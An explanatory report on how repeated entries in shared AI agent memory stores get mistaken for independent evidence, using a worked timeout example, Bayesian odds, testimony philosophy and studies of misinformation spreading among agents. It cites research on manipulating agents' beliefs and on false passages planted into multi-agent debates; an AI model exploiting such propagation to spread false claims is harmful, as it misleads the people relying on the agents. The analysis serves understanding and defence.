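# Circular self-confirmation in shared agent memory: when repeated entries are mistaken for independent evidence

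## What does it mean for agents to mistake one claim for several?

In circular self-confirmation, one AI agent writes a claim in a shared collection of notes, other agents add notes repeating it, and a later reader counts the repetitions as separate pieces of evidence. No agent has to lie for this to happen. The first may have made an honest mistake, and the others may have faithfully repeated what they read. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) write mainly about deliberate manipulation, but also point out that accounts built on one unsupported inference can appear to corroborate each other when readers repeat them in good faith.

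### Agents, their context and the common store

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task in steps, using tools and reading what they return. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". At each step, the model can draw only on what training stored in its weights and the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. Instructions, earlier messages, tool results and the model's own output all have to fit inside the window, and models recall its contents less accurately as it fills up.

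Agents therefore summarise a lot. In the designs Anthropic describes, a lead agent gives parts of a job to subagents. A subagent that has used tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000, which has room for the finding but little explanation of how the subagent reached it.

Agents also write notes outside the context window. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that sessions on the company's platform for hosted agents start with a fresh context by default, so an agent loses whatever it worked out in the last session unless it wrote it into a memory store. A store is a directory of text files that the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools, and a developer can attach one store to many sessions. In this report, "shared memory", or "the store", means a lasting collection of this kind that several agents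 can read and write, and an "entry" is one note in it.

A store may hold thousands of entries, so something has to select the few that go into the agent's window. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, describes a memory for its Copilot coding agents that simply loads the most recent entries. A common alternative is retrieval by similarity. Software turns each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get nearby numbers. It does the same with the current question and returns the entries closest to it. Paraphrases of one claim sit close together, so a question near one of them is near the rest too. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Memory Majority* that this kind of retrieval picks too many entries with a common origin and too few of the independent ones that could correct them.

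Notation from *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps identify the step where the problem starts. M is the store and o is the agent's current observation. The agent retrieves some entries, z = Read(M, o), acts on o and z, observes a result o′, and then updates the store. When it writes the new entry, its context window contains o and o′, which came from the world, and z, which came from the store. Write-back means writing an entry whose claim comes wholly or partly from z. Once in M, that entry looks like any other, and the next reader may retrieve it alongside the entry it restates.

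### Four entries about one timeout

Suppose a team of agents looks after a web service. Agent A reads a log, L, in which a client program retries its request every 30 seconds. A mistakes the retry interval for the service's timeout, the time after which the service drops a slow request, and records it as entry m1. Agent B retrieves m1 while drafting documentation and rephrases it as m2. Agent C tidies the notes and summarises m1 and m2 as m3. Agent D, which hasn't seen the log or the other entries, runs a test, T, by sending slow requests and watching when the service drops them. It records the result as m4.

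| Entry | Writer | Claim in the entry | What the writer worked from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | A | The service times out at 30 seconds | log L, misread | L |
| m2 | B | Slow requests fail after half a minute | m1 | L |
| m3 | C | Known limit: 30-second timeout | m1 and m2 | L |
| m4 | D | The service times out at 60 seconds | test T | T |

A fifth agent now needs the timeout and retrieves all four entries. Three of them support 30 seconds, but those three all come from log L, while D's entry comes from test T, so there is one source on each side. This tie does not prove that D is right, but it gives the fifth agent a reason to reread L or rerun T. If the agent counted entries instead, the three-to-one lead would give it a reason to skip that check.

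A source, or root, is the observation, document or measurement that starts a chain of entries. An entry's lineage is the chain leading back to its sources; for m3, it runs through m2 and m1 to L. If roots(m) is the set of sources in m's lineage, then roots(m1) = roots(m2) = roots(m3) = {L}, and roots(m4) = {T}. Counting by sources means pooling the roots of all the entries on each side and counting the distinct ones.

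An entry is a copy, however it is worded, if its support for its claim comes entirely from earlier entries. Entry m2 is a copy of m1 even though they share hardly any words. Entry m4 differs from m1 by only one number, but it is not a copy and does not agree with m1. C's summary is also a copy, because C only compared two notes and did not check the log or the service. If B had read log L itself before writing m2, the entry would have been somewhere between a copy and independent evidence, because a second reading can catch a mistake by A but not an error in the log.

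Two pieces of support for a claim are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. We need that condition because accurate sources also agree with each other, since they report the same fact. Suppose the timeout really is 60 seconds and A got it wrong. Then B is almost certainly wrong too, because B took its figure from A, but A's mistake gives us no information about whether D's test went wrong.

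A false majority is a majority of entries that comes from counting one source several times, as with the three entries for 30 seconds. If A, B and C on a second team had each run their own test and got 30 seconds, the lead of three to one would be evidence for 30 seconds, and D would have good reason to check its equipment. The two teams could leave exactly the same sentences in the store, so a reader who has only those sentences cannot tell which team wrote them.

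### Reading, restating, and meeting one's own note

A claim can gain apparent support from a shared store in several ways, and they are worth keeping apart because they leave different traces.

Shared reading can make one claim look like several. If agents B, C and D all read m1 and write nothing, the store still holds only one entry giving the timeout as 30 seconds, so a count of entries would be correct. But an operator who asked all three agents for the timeout might well get three matching answers. To explain the agreement, the operator would need a record of which agents read which entries.

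Agents may read each other's notes even when nobody has set up the store for that purpose. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents found and used each other's results in a scratch store within 20 steps, although no one had presented the store as shared. The agents do not seem to have been writing for each other. Under one form of the instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 trials where other agents could see it and in all 50 where none could. Its prompts were the same in both conditions, so it could not tell them apart, and it appears to have been keeping notes for its own use. It is still unclear whether agents ever write in order to be read, but this hardly matters for a reader such as B, which can end up using notes A wrote for itself as evidence.

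Write-back, which produced m2 and m3, changes the store itself. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that restates a belief it retrieved adds agreement but no independent evidence. The copies also outlast the original. m2 and m3 remain even if A notices its mistake and deletes m1, so the false claim still leads by two entries to one. A full log of reads is not enough to trace which entries came from which. The test system that Li and colleagues built logs every retrieval, but it cannot directly show which of the retrieved beliefs an agent restated in its next claim, so they had to rely on what the agents declared.

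An agent can also mistake its own old note for independent evidence. A week later, A starts a new session with nothing in its context to show that it wrote m1. It sees another 30-second retry, suspects a 30-second timeout, searches the store and finds m1, which says the same. If A treats m1 as confirmation, it has confirmed its guess with its own earlier guess. This takes only one agent and one entry, so counting entries would not reveal the problem. A record of who wrote each entry might help, provided that A checks it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* excludes an agent's reads of its own entries from its measure of reads across agents, because they pass no information between agents.

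A single misreading can pass through all three in sequence. B reads m1, writes m2, then finds m2 in a later session and becomes more confident.

### Agents that err alike without copying

Agents may also agree on a falsehood because they run on the same model. Suppose B never sees m1 but reads a different log of the same service, with the same kind of retry line. B makes the same mistake as A because their shared model tends to misread such lines. The two entries have separate sources and no shared lineage, which is necessary for independence but not sufficient. They are still not independent support in the sense above, because B is more likely to be wrong when A is.

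In principle, an experiment can separate the two by removing m1 before B starts work and checking whether B still writes "30 seconds". If it doesn't, B got the claim from the store. If it does, B got the claim some other way, which might be through a shared habit of the model or because the claim is true.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes two pathways within what it calls false consensus. In the structural pathway, agents' errors are correlated because they share a base model, training or prompts, while in the dynamic pathway, agents move towards the position other agents appear to hold. For the structural pathway, it cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This figure is less striking if there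 were very few wrong answers to choose from, since two models would then often agree by chance. Still, these were different models answering separately, with no shared store.

Copying and shared misreading need different remedies. A perfect record of lineage would show that m2 and m3 are copies, but it would not help when two agents misread two logs in the same way. Running B and C on other companies' models might prevent the shared misreading, but not the duplication that occurs when both take the figure from m1.

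### The names, and why the problem arose

Several papers from 2026 named this problem, but their terms do not all cover the same part of it. Lin and colleagues use "memory correlation bias" for counting entries with a common source or bias as though they were independent, and they also use the term "false majority". *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) uses "false promotion" for admitting a claim to long-term memory when the evidence does not justify it, typically because copies were mistaken for separate observations. This report uses the term "false admission" instead. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) uses "false corroboration" for cases where several summaries or paraphrases of one upstream source are mistaken for a consensus.

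Other terms describe a single agent working from its own notes. Liao and colleagues describe self-reinforcing error, in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and so never makes the observation that could overturn it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use "error reproduction" for mistakes that an agent regenerates each time it draws lessons from its work and then applies them. *KEEPER* (2026) uses "self-consistency bias" for a false claim that survives repeated rewrites of a memory.

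This mistake predates shared agent memory. Database research from 2009 had already made the point that agreement among sources that copy each other is not evidence, according to Li and colleagues. The mistake became a practical problem for agents once their notes persisted between sessions. Before that, A's misreading could mislead only A, and only until the session ended. In persistent shared memory, the misreading reaches agents that never saw L and have no way of asking A what it saw.

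Research systems with lasting memory date back to at least 2023, but shared stores became an ordinary product feature in 2026. In January, GitHub described an opt-in memory that lets Copilot's coding agent, code reviewer and command-line tool learn from one another's entries. In GitHub's own trial, developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83 per cent without. *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) reports that by March the feature was on by default for individual subscribers. Each entry cites the lines of code behind its fact, and the agent is instructed to check those lines before relying on the entry, so it can often get back to the equivalent of L. A finding with no line of code behind it, such as the result of last week's test, is harder to check this way.

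Anthropic's stores are more general. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced that several agents can work in one store at the same time. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) added "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stores, extracts patterns such as workflows that agents converge on, and reorganises the memory around them. A process that looks for recurrence would count m1, m2 and m3 as a recurring pattern. Every change to these stores creates a version that records the session responsible, so a developer could easily find out that C wrote m3, and when. But to find out that m3 came from m1 and m2, the developer would have to check what C's session had read before writing it.

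## How much is agreement worth when the reports share a source?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on what an agreeing report is worth. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds on a claim H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a report comes in, the reader multiplies the odds by the report's likelihood ratio:

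new odds = old odds × P(report | H) / P(report | not H)

The ratio is the probability of the report if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A report that was equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

### Three reports, or one report three times

In the timeout example, let H be the claim that the service times out at 30 seconds. Suppose the fifth agent gives H odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2, before it opens the store, and that an agent investigating for itself reports 30 seconds with probability 0.75 if H is true and 0.25 if H is false. All figures in the example are illustrative. Entry m1 then has a ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability of H to 3/7, or about 0.43.

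What B's entry adds depends on how likely B was to write it once A had written m1. Its ratio is therefore:

P(B reports 30 | A reports 30, H) / P(B reports 30 | A reports 30, not H)

If B and C had each run a separate test, A's report would make no difference to these probabilities, and each entry would have a ratio of 3. The three ratios multiply to 27, so the odds would be 27 to 4 and the probability 0.87. But if B and C just reword what they read, they would have written "30 seconds" after reading m1 whether or not it was true. Both probabilities are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and the fifth agent should stay at 0.43.

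D's contrary entry makes the error easier to see. If D's test is as reliable as the other agents' investigations, D's report against H has a ratio of 1/3. Counting entries then gives odds of 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69, while counting sources multiplies the starting odds by 3 and then by 1/3, which returns the probability to 0.2.

### Writers who sometimes copy

An agent may sometimes copy and sometimes investigate. Suppose B copies m1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise tests the service itself. If H is true, B agrees with A with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. If H is false, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. B's entry therefore has a ratio of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and so does C's if C behaves the same way. Together, the two entries raise the probability of H from 0.43 to only 0.48.

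| Chance that each later writer copies | Ratio of each later entry | Probability of H after all three entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 |

Agreement from about ten writers that each copy four times in five provides as much evidence as agreement from one that always investigates. B can contradict m1 only if it has run the test, so a contrary entry from B has a ratio of 0.05/0.15, or 1/3, the same as if B never copied. A reader that discounts everything B writes because B usually copies would also be discounting these contrary entries, which are the most informative ones B can write.

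The calculation assumes that B's own investigation doesn't share A's errors. If B only reread log L, the true ratio would be lower still.

The same arithmetic applies when an agent rereads its own note. Suppose the fifth agent has read m1, reached odds of 3 to 4, and recorded 30 seconds as the most likely value. If it later treats its own note as a new report with a ratio of 3, the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability 0.69. Doing this a second time raises the probability to 0.87, which is what three separate investigations would have justified. The correct ratio for the note is 1, because the agent would have written the same note after reading m1 whether or not H was true.

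An agent that has lost both m1 and the belief it formed from m1 can still use the note in place of the lost evidence. It starts again from odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies by 3 once. It makes an error if it updates on the note when its belief already includes that evidence.

### The effective number of sources

Often we know that a group of agents tends to make the same errors, but not which agents copied which. In that case, the effective number of sources roughly measures how much evidence their agreement provides.

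Suppose n agents estimate the timeout. Their errors all have the same variance, s², and any two errors have the same correlation, r. The variance of the average of their estimates is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would do as well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

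Ten agents whose errors have a correlation r of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. A hundred would be worth 1.98, and no number could be worth more than 1/r, which is 2. Averaging cancels the error peculiar to each agent but not the error they share. The algebra also works for yes-or-no votes written as 1 or 0.

In the formula, r is the correlation between errors with the truth held fixed, not the raw rate of agreement. The formula also applies to a plain average in which every agent counts equally, which matters when some sources are copied more than others. In the store of four timeout entries, three of the six possible pairs are pairs of copies, so the average correlation is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.6, even though there are two sources. The effective number is below 2 because a plain average gives log L three-quarters of the weight. A reader that merged the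 copies first would get the full 2.

The formula also doesn't measure how convincing a unanimous vote is. Suppose twenty agents each copy A with probability 0.8 and otherwise run their own tests. The effective number for the average of all 21 reports is about 1.5. But if all 21 agree, multiplying the likelihood ratios shows they are worth about three independent reports, because each of the twenty had some chance to dissent and none did.

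### Why a larger majority may be no safer

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* summarises its two conditions: each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and the members' chances of being right are independent. When both hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For instance, if each agent is right with probability 0.75, a majority of three is right with probability 0.84 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.97.

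The theorem works because the share of correct votes in a large independent group settles close to 0.75, well above half. Without independence, the share need not settle there. If ten of the eleven agents copy the first, the majority is right exactly when the first agent is, with probability 0.75, and adding more copiers doesn't change that probability.

A shared weakness has a similar effect without any copying. Suppose one log in five misleads every agent that reads it, while on the other logs each agent is right 15 times in 16. Each agent is then right 75 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote among many agents will be right on nearly all the ordinary logs and wrong on all the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 80 per cent, instead of the 100 per cent it would approach if the agents' errors were independent. The vote is unanimous on the misleading logs, so a reader that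 goes by the size of the majority would be most confident there.

Dellsén notes that versions of the theorem exist for weaker forms of independence, but that these concern the size of a group, not how much its members influence each other. His own proof compares two groups of equal size. Members of either group are equally likely to accept H, and the two groups are equally likely to agree on H when it is true. Under those conditions, agreement in the group whose members' opinions depend less on one another makes H more probable than agreement in the other group does.

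This result depends largely on the second condition. If two groups agree on the truth equally often and one of them agrees less often overall, that group must agree less often on falsehoods. The proof therefore doesn't establish that agents working separately will share fewer errors, and we would need evidence about the agents to show that.

### Independent witnesses and unlikely details

When witnesses are independent, their agreement can be worth more than the plausibility of the claim would suggest. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann treat a good fit between reports as raising confidence when the sources are independent and partially reliable. Their chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses what they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses may inspire more confidence with an unlikely story than with a likelier one.

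In the timeout example, suppose each writer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful writers always report the true timeout. Careless writers guess, choosing 30 seconds half the time, because it is a common setting, and 47 seconds one time in fifty. The reader starts by giving 30 seconds a probability of 0.2 and 47 seconds a probability of 0.01.

| | One report | Two independent reports | One report and a copy |
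|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 30 seconds, if reported | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Probability of 47 seconds, if reported | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

After one report of 47 seconds, 30 seconds is more probable than 47. After two independent reports of 47, 47 is much more probable, since two careless writers would rarely guess the same unusual number. The first report also lowers the probability that its writer is careful from 0.5 to 0.33, and the second raises it to 0.94. McGrew (2025) makes the same general point in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, that an improbable report can lower a witness's credibility and agreement between independent witnesses can restore it.

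The last column of the table shows the risk for a shared store. An unusual detail that appears in two entries is strong evidence if the writers worked separately, but the second entry adds no evidence if its writer copied the first. A reader that mistakes the copy for an independent report goes from 0.34 to 0.96, a much larger error than the same mistake causes when the repeated value is 30 seconds.

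### Can a follower add anything?

Philosophers have argued over how to classify writers that take a claim entirely from someone else but might have rejected it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether the number on each side should matter. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

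Goldman then shows that even a follower who repeats the guru's opinion only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the opinion is true or false. He calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, gives the example of a student who rolls a die during a logic exam, copies his neighbour's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. He is right more often than not, and he sometimes disagrees with her, but someone who has seen her answer learns from his only how the die fell. An agent that copies m1 four times in five and otherwise picks yes or no at random likewise adds no evidence for someone who has seen m1. The writer in the earlier calculation had a ratio above 1 because it tested the service when it wasn't copying.

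Goldman says a second opinion can add support in two ways. It can be entirely independent of the first, as D's test is, or it can come from checking the first person's reasons against objections that person never considered. He concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that it is not always true that wholly dependent opinions add nothing, as Goldman's principle holds. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster. People who know the forecaster's record may be unable to predict the weather themselves but good at telling who can. Their decision to rely on this forecaster is then some evidence for the forecast.

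Jennifer Lackey, whose 2013 argument Barnett sets out and answers, reaches a similar conclusion. She holds that a follower depends on a source autonomously if it assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what it already believes. Such a follower can add support even if its opinion rests completely on the source. Lackey accepts that a follower that repeats the source uncritically adds nothing, but she attributes this to its irrationality rather than its dependence.

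Barnett doubts that irrationality can be the whole explanation. He imagines millions of people who determine the sex of chickens by the same method, which is 90 per cent reliable and which nobody ever misapplies. They are rational, and they may have learned the method separately. If they all judge a chicken to be male, an observer should be 90 per cent confident that it is, the same as after hearing just one of them. Agents that apply the same method in the same way would likewise count as one report, even if none of them had read another's notes.

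A numerical example makes the dispute look smaller. Suppose, as in the previous example, that A is equally likely to be careful or careless. B never looks at the log or the service, but it knows something of A's past work. It repeats a careful agent's notes 90 per cent of the time and a careless agent's 30 per cent. If H is false and A has still reported 30 seconds, A must be careless, so B repeats m1 with probability 0.3. If H is true, A's report makes it two-thirds likely that A is careful, so B repeats m1 with probability 0.7. B's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and raises the probability of H from 0.43 to 0.64.

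Coady is right, then, that a writer can take a claim wholly from someone else and still add support for it. But Goldman's algebra still holds, because B is more likely to repeat A when A is right, so B isn't a non-discriminating reflector. Any rule that judges independence only by where a claim came from fails here, because B also relied on what it knew about A. A reader needs to know about that second input to weigh B's entry.

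Barnett's own test is whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. Suppose the fifth agent already knows that B has checked A's record and approved of it. B's repetition of m1 is then predictable and has a ratio of 1, because the approval was the useful evidence. The same reasoning limits how far Coady's argument applies to a store. If B approves of A and then repeats ten of A's notes, the reader has learned one thing about A and should count it only once.

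Coady also extends his argument to rumours. People tend to pass on what they find plausible, so he thinks a community filters rumours, and that a rumour usually deserves more belief as it spreads. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument about judging experts persuasive but rejects this extension, because a group may find a false claim plausible when it fits the group's other false beliefs. Alexandra does cite research in which workplace rumours tended to be accurate and became more so over time. But people in a workplace often have a stake in getting the facts right, some of them have relevant information, and they know which colleagues are unreliable.

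A store of agents' notes may lack all three advantages. If the agents run on the same model, a misreading that seemed plausible to A will probably seem plausible to B and C. The store may also not show that reports were filtered. If three agents repeat m1 while seventeen others test it, find it wrong and write nothing, the next reader will find only the three endorsements.

### An agent that checks before it repeats

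Suppose B reads m1, checks it, and repeats it only if it passes. Let k be the probability that the check rejects a false claim, and f the probability that it rejects a true one. B's repetition then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − f)/(1 − k). If k and f are equal, the ratio is 1 and B is a non-discriminating reflector, however much work the check involved.

Barnett describes a student who copies his neighbour's answer but has a 50 per cent chance of correcting it if it is wrong. If he never spoils a correct answer, k is 0.5, f is 0, and his agreement has a ratio of 2. When the neighbour is right five times in six, this agreement raises an observer's confidence from 0.83 to 0.91. Agreement from a student as accurate as the neighbour but working independently would raise it to 0.96. In the timeout example, an equally good check would raise the reader's confidence from 0.43 to 0.60. If C then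 runs a check that fails in exactly the same cases as B's, C's approval adds nothing. If the two checks fail independently, C's approval doubles the odds again, raising the probability to 0.75.

GitHub instructs its Copilot agents to make a check of this kind by reading the cited lines of code before relying on a memory. The check's value depends on how often an agent notices that the lines don't support the claim. If B rereads log L and catches a misreading like A's only one time in ten, its agreement has a ratio of 1.11, about the same as for the writer that copies four times in five. If B instead sends the service some slow requests, it could catch nearly every false claim about the timeout, even though without m1 it would never have thought to test for 30 seconds.

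A check can even be worth more than a separate investigation. In the timeout example, an independent report has a ratio of 3. A check that rejects no true claims has the same ratio if it catches two-thirds of false ones, and a ratio of 5 if it catches four-fifths. Barnett makes a similar point about people with complementary skills. If two people are each right five times in six but are never wrong on the same question, an answer they agree on is certain to be correct. Two independent people of the same accuracy could not provide that certainty by agreeing.

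## How does one entry come back as agreement from several agents?

Ordinary operations on the store turn Agent A's misreading into a majority. Each operation leaves out information that a later reader would need to see that the majority has a single source. Some of that information is still in the store, where a better search could find it. The rest exists only in the session of the agent that wrote the entry, and is lost when that session ends.

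### From a log line to a team verdict

When A writes m1, its context window still contains the line it misread in log L, but A records only its conclusion. A could have copied the line into the entry by adding a dozen words, and B might then have noticed that the line was about retries. A pointer to the log would work nearly as well, as long as someone keeps the log.

When B rewords m1 as m2, it leaves out where the claim came from. This is the easiest time to record the link, because B's context window holds both texts, but agents can't be relied on to do it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, agents running on Qwen3.5-9B never declared which shared entries a claim rested on. When the store accepted every claim, agents running on Llama-3.1-8B made about seven false claims per trial, against fewer than one for each of the other three models. Most of the Llama agents' false claims were restatements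 with no citation. Software could instead record the link by attaching to each new entry a list of everything the agent had retrieved. The list would include entries the agent didn't use, but m1 would be on it.

B can also depend on m1 without repeating it. If B writes "set the client to give up after 25 seconds", the figure of 30 no longer appears, but the advice makes sense only if m1 is true. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count this as adopting the claim and point out that matching text will not find every such case.

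A store may check for duplicates before it accepts m2. A check based on wording would miss m2, which shares no words with m1. Loosening the check enough to catch m2 would also merge m1 with the nearly identical m4 and remove the dissent. Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but they too can place two sentences that differ by one number very close together. Li and colleagues gave an agent a false document and a copy of it. Rules that merged sources by surface similarity always rejected the claim when the copy was word for word, but admitted it in 72 per cent of trials when the copy was reworded.

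Merging duplicate entries corrects the count but leaves the error in place. Li and colleagues also tested Mem0, a memory system that merges duplicates as agents write. It absorbed 86 per cent of the Llama agents' entries, mostly by merging false claims into false entries already in the store. The store still held a false belief at the end of 60 per cent of trials, compared with 63 per cent without Mem0.

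C's summary, m3, can change the form of a claim as well as its wording. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured the effect in a line of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second computed changes and ratios, the third turned these into prose, and the fourth reviewed the text. Each agent saw only the previous agent's output. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first stage. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, flagged 72 per cent of them at that stage but only 51 per cent in the reviewed report. In their example, a wrong figure for Boeing's costs becomes a percentage increase, which is then attributed to supply chains. To check the percentage, a reader would have to find two figures and redo the calculation, and the explanation has no source.

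In the same study, a program that checked the numbers at every handoff left 16 per cent of the errors in the final report, while a single check at the end left 58 per cent. The design favoured the early checks, because nobody could correct an error flagged at the end. Even so, the first check alone caught 75 per cent of the errors, and the later checks raised this only to 77 per cent. For a store, this suggests checking a claim before anyone builds on it. C could also have kept the origin of its summary by copying the source of m1 and m2, "log L", into m3.

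Suppose E, the fifth agent, searches the store to find out whether the 30-second timeout also applies to uploads, and the search returns three entries. The question mentions 30 seconds, so m1, m2 and m3 may well rank above m4 and fill all three places. E then has no sign that anyone disagrees. This loss is reversible because m4 is still in the store, and a search that reserved one place for an entry with a different answer would return it.

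Li and colleagues' results suggest that this place would be worth keeping. They had an agent answer questions from the store alone. When it could see one false entry and no true one, it asserted the false value in 98 per cent of 553 cases. When it could also see a true entry, it gave only the false value in 15 per cent of 160 cases. With two false entries beside the true one, it did so in none of eight cases, and with three or more, in 42 per cent of only 24 cases. The true entries had an advantage that m4 lacks, because in all these scenarios an authoritative source later confirmed the truth.

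E, or a separate judge, then counts the entries. The count is three to one if E gets all four entries and unanimous if it gets only the top three. The result might be "30 seconds, high confidence", without the entries E counted or their sources. E could easily list the entries, but it can list their sources only if A, B and C recorded them.

Finally, E writes the verdict into the store as m5: "Timeout confirmed at 30 seconds after review." This looks stronger to the next reader than any of the entries it is based on, because it mentions a review. But E didn't look at the log or the service, so m5 is a copy too. If E labeled m5 as a verdict and listed the entries it had counted, later readers could leave m5 out of their own counts. Without the label, the next count is four to one. If C then tidies the store and deletes m4 as an outlier, the store loses its only result from an actual test.

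Each of these steps can happen without introducing a new false claim. When Li and colleagues stopped agents running on Claude Opus 5 from reading the store, the agents made far fewer claims, but almost as many false claims entered the store.

### An urn in which nobody learns anything

A Pólya urn, a standard model of random copying in probability theory, shows how an early lead can persist. It is an illustration here, not a finding about agents. The store starts with the four timeout entries, three false and one true. In each round, an agent draws one entry at random, writes a copy of it, and leaves both in the store, without reading a log or running a test.

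The chance of copying a false entry always equals the current share of false entries, so the expected share stays at three-quarters however long the process runs. Individual stores drift from that average, and each settles at its own share. The long-run false share follows a Beta(3,1) distribution, so the probability that it ends below x is x³. False entries therefore end up in the majority with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. In about 27 per cent of stores, they end up as more than nine-tenths of the entries.

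Where a store settles depends heavily on its first few draws:

| Entries when copying starts | Chance that false entries end up in the majority |
|---|---|
| 3 false, 1 true | 0.875 |
| 4 false, 1 true (first copy was of a false entry) | 0.94 |
| 3 false, 2 true (first copy was of the true entry) | 0.69 |
| 1 false, 1 true (copies merged beforehand) | 0.50 |

A single draw at the start moves the chance from 0.875 to either 0.94 or 0.69, but once the store has a hundred entries, one more copy changes the false share by less than a percentage point. A stable majority at that stage shows only that the store has grown large, though someone looking at it might think the question is settled.

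If agents follow the majority instead of drawing at random, the outcome doesn't depend on chance. The first agent sees three false entries and one true one and writes a fourth false entry, the next writes a fifth, and the false share climbs towards 100 per cent. An agent that reads only three entries, chosen at random, and follows their majority also writes a false entry every time, because the store has only one true entry and any three must include at least two false ones.

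The difference between the two habits matters even more when some agents check the facts themselves. Suppose one writer in ten tests the service and correctly records 60 seconds, while the other nine copy. If the copiers pick entries at random, the expected share of false entries falls, but it doesn't drop below one half until the store holds about 250 entries. If the copiers follow the majority, the false share settles at around 90 per cent. The correct entries have only a 1 in 81 chance of ever drawing level, because they have to make up a deficit of two entries while copies arrive nine times as often.

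Real stores differ from the urn in ways that could help or hurt. Similarity search does not draw at random, and agents may distrust a note that looks wrong. In a store that loads only the most recent entries, as GitHub's does, m4 would no longer be loaded once enough copies had arrived after it, and would come back only if someone repeated the test.

### What happens when one agent in a group is misled

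Experiments with real models show how often agents take up a false claim from one another, though most of these experiments use conversations instead of a lasting store. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had three copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, for up to five turns. None, one, two or all three of the agents had first read the same false passage, presented as extra information. No agent was told to deceive. The experiment covered three open-weight models and questions on commonsense reasoning, moral judgement and factual knowledge.

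Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies that answered separately, with the same number of them misled. This separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. With one misled agent in three, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debaters decided by voting. The groups coped with a single misled member mainly because the other two outnumbered it.

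The majority often outvoted a misled agent without changing that agent's answer. In five-agent debates on the commonsense questions, only 10 to 36 per cent of the misled agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. This would matter more if the group had a shared store, because an outvoted agent could still save its own answer there, and a later reader might find that answer but not the result of the vote.

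The false answer spread because the misled agent disagreed with its peers much more often than other agents did, which gave it more chances to persuade them. In any one disagreement, an agent that hadn't read the passage was no more likely to switch to the misled agent's answer than to any other dissenter's. Others adopted the misled agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62 per cent of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17 per cent).

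The condition closest to a shared store is the one in which all three agents read the same passage. Accuracy was 14 to 47 percentage points lower than in debates without the passage, and the group did worse than a single agent that hadn't seen it. But when most or all of the agents were misled, debate was more accurate than the separate vote for two of the three models, by up to 24 points when the debaters voted on the answer and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer decided. Agents that have all read m1 might therefore sometimes persuade each other to reject it, even if none of them has seen m4.

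When all three agents had read the passage and the answer was decided by vote, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims after the others had stated their answers and just before the vote, never raised accuracy.

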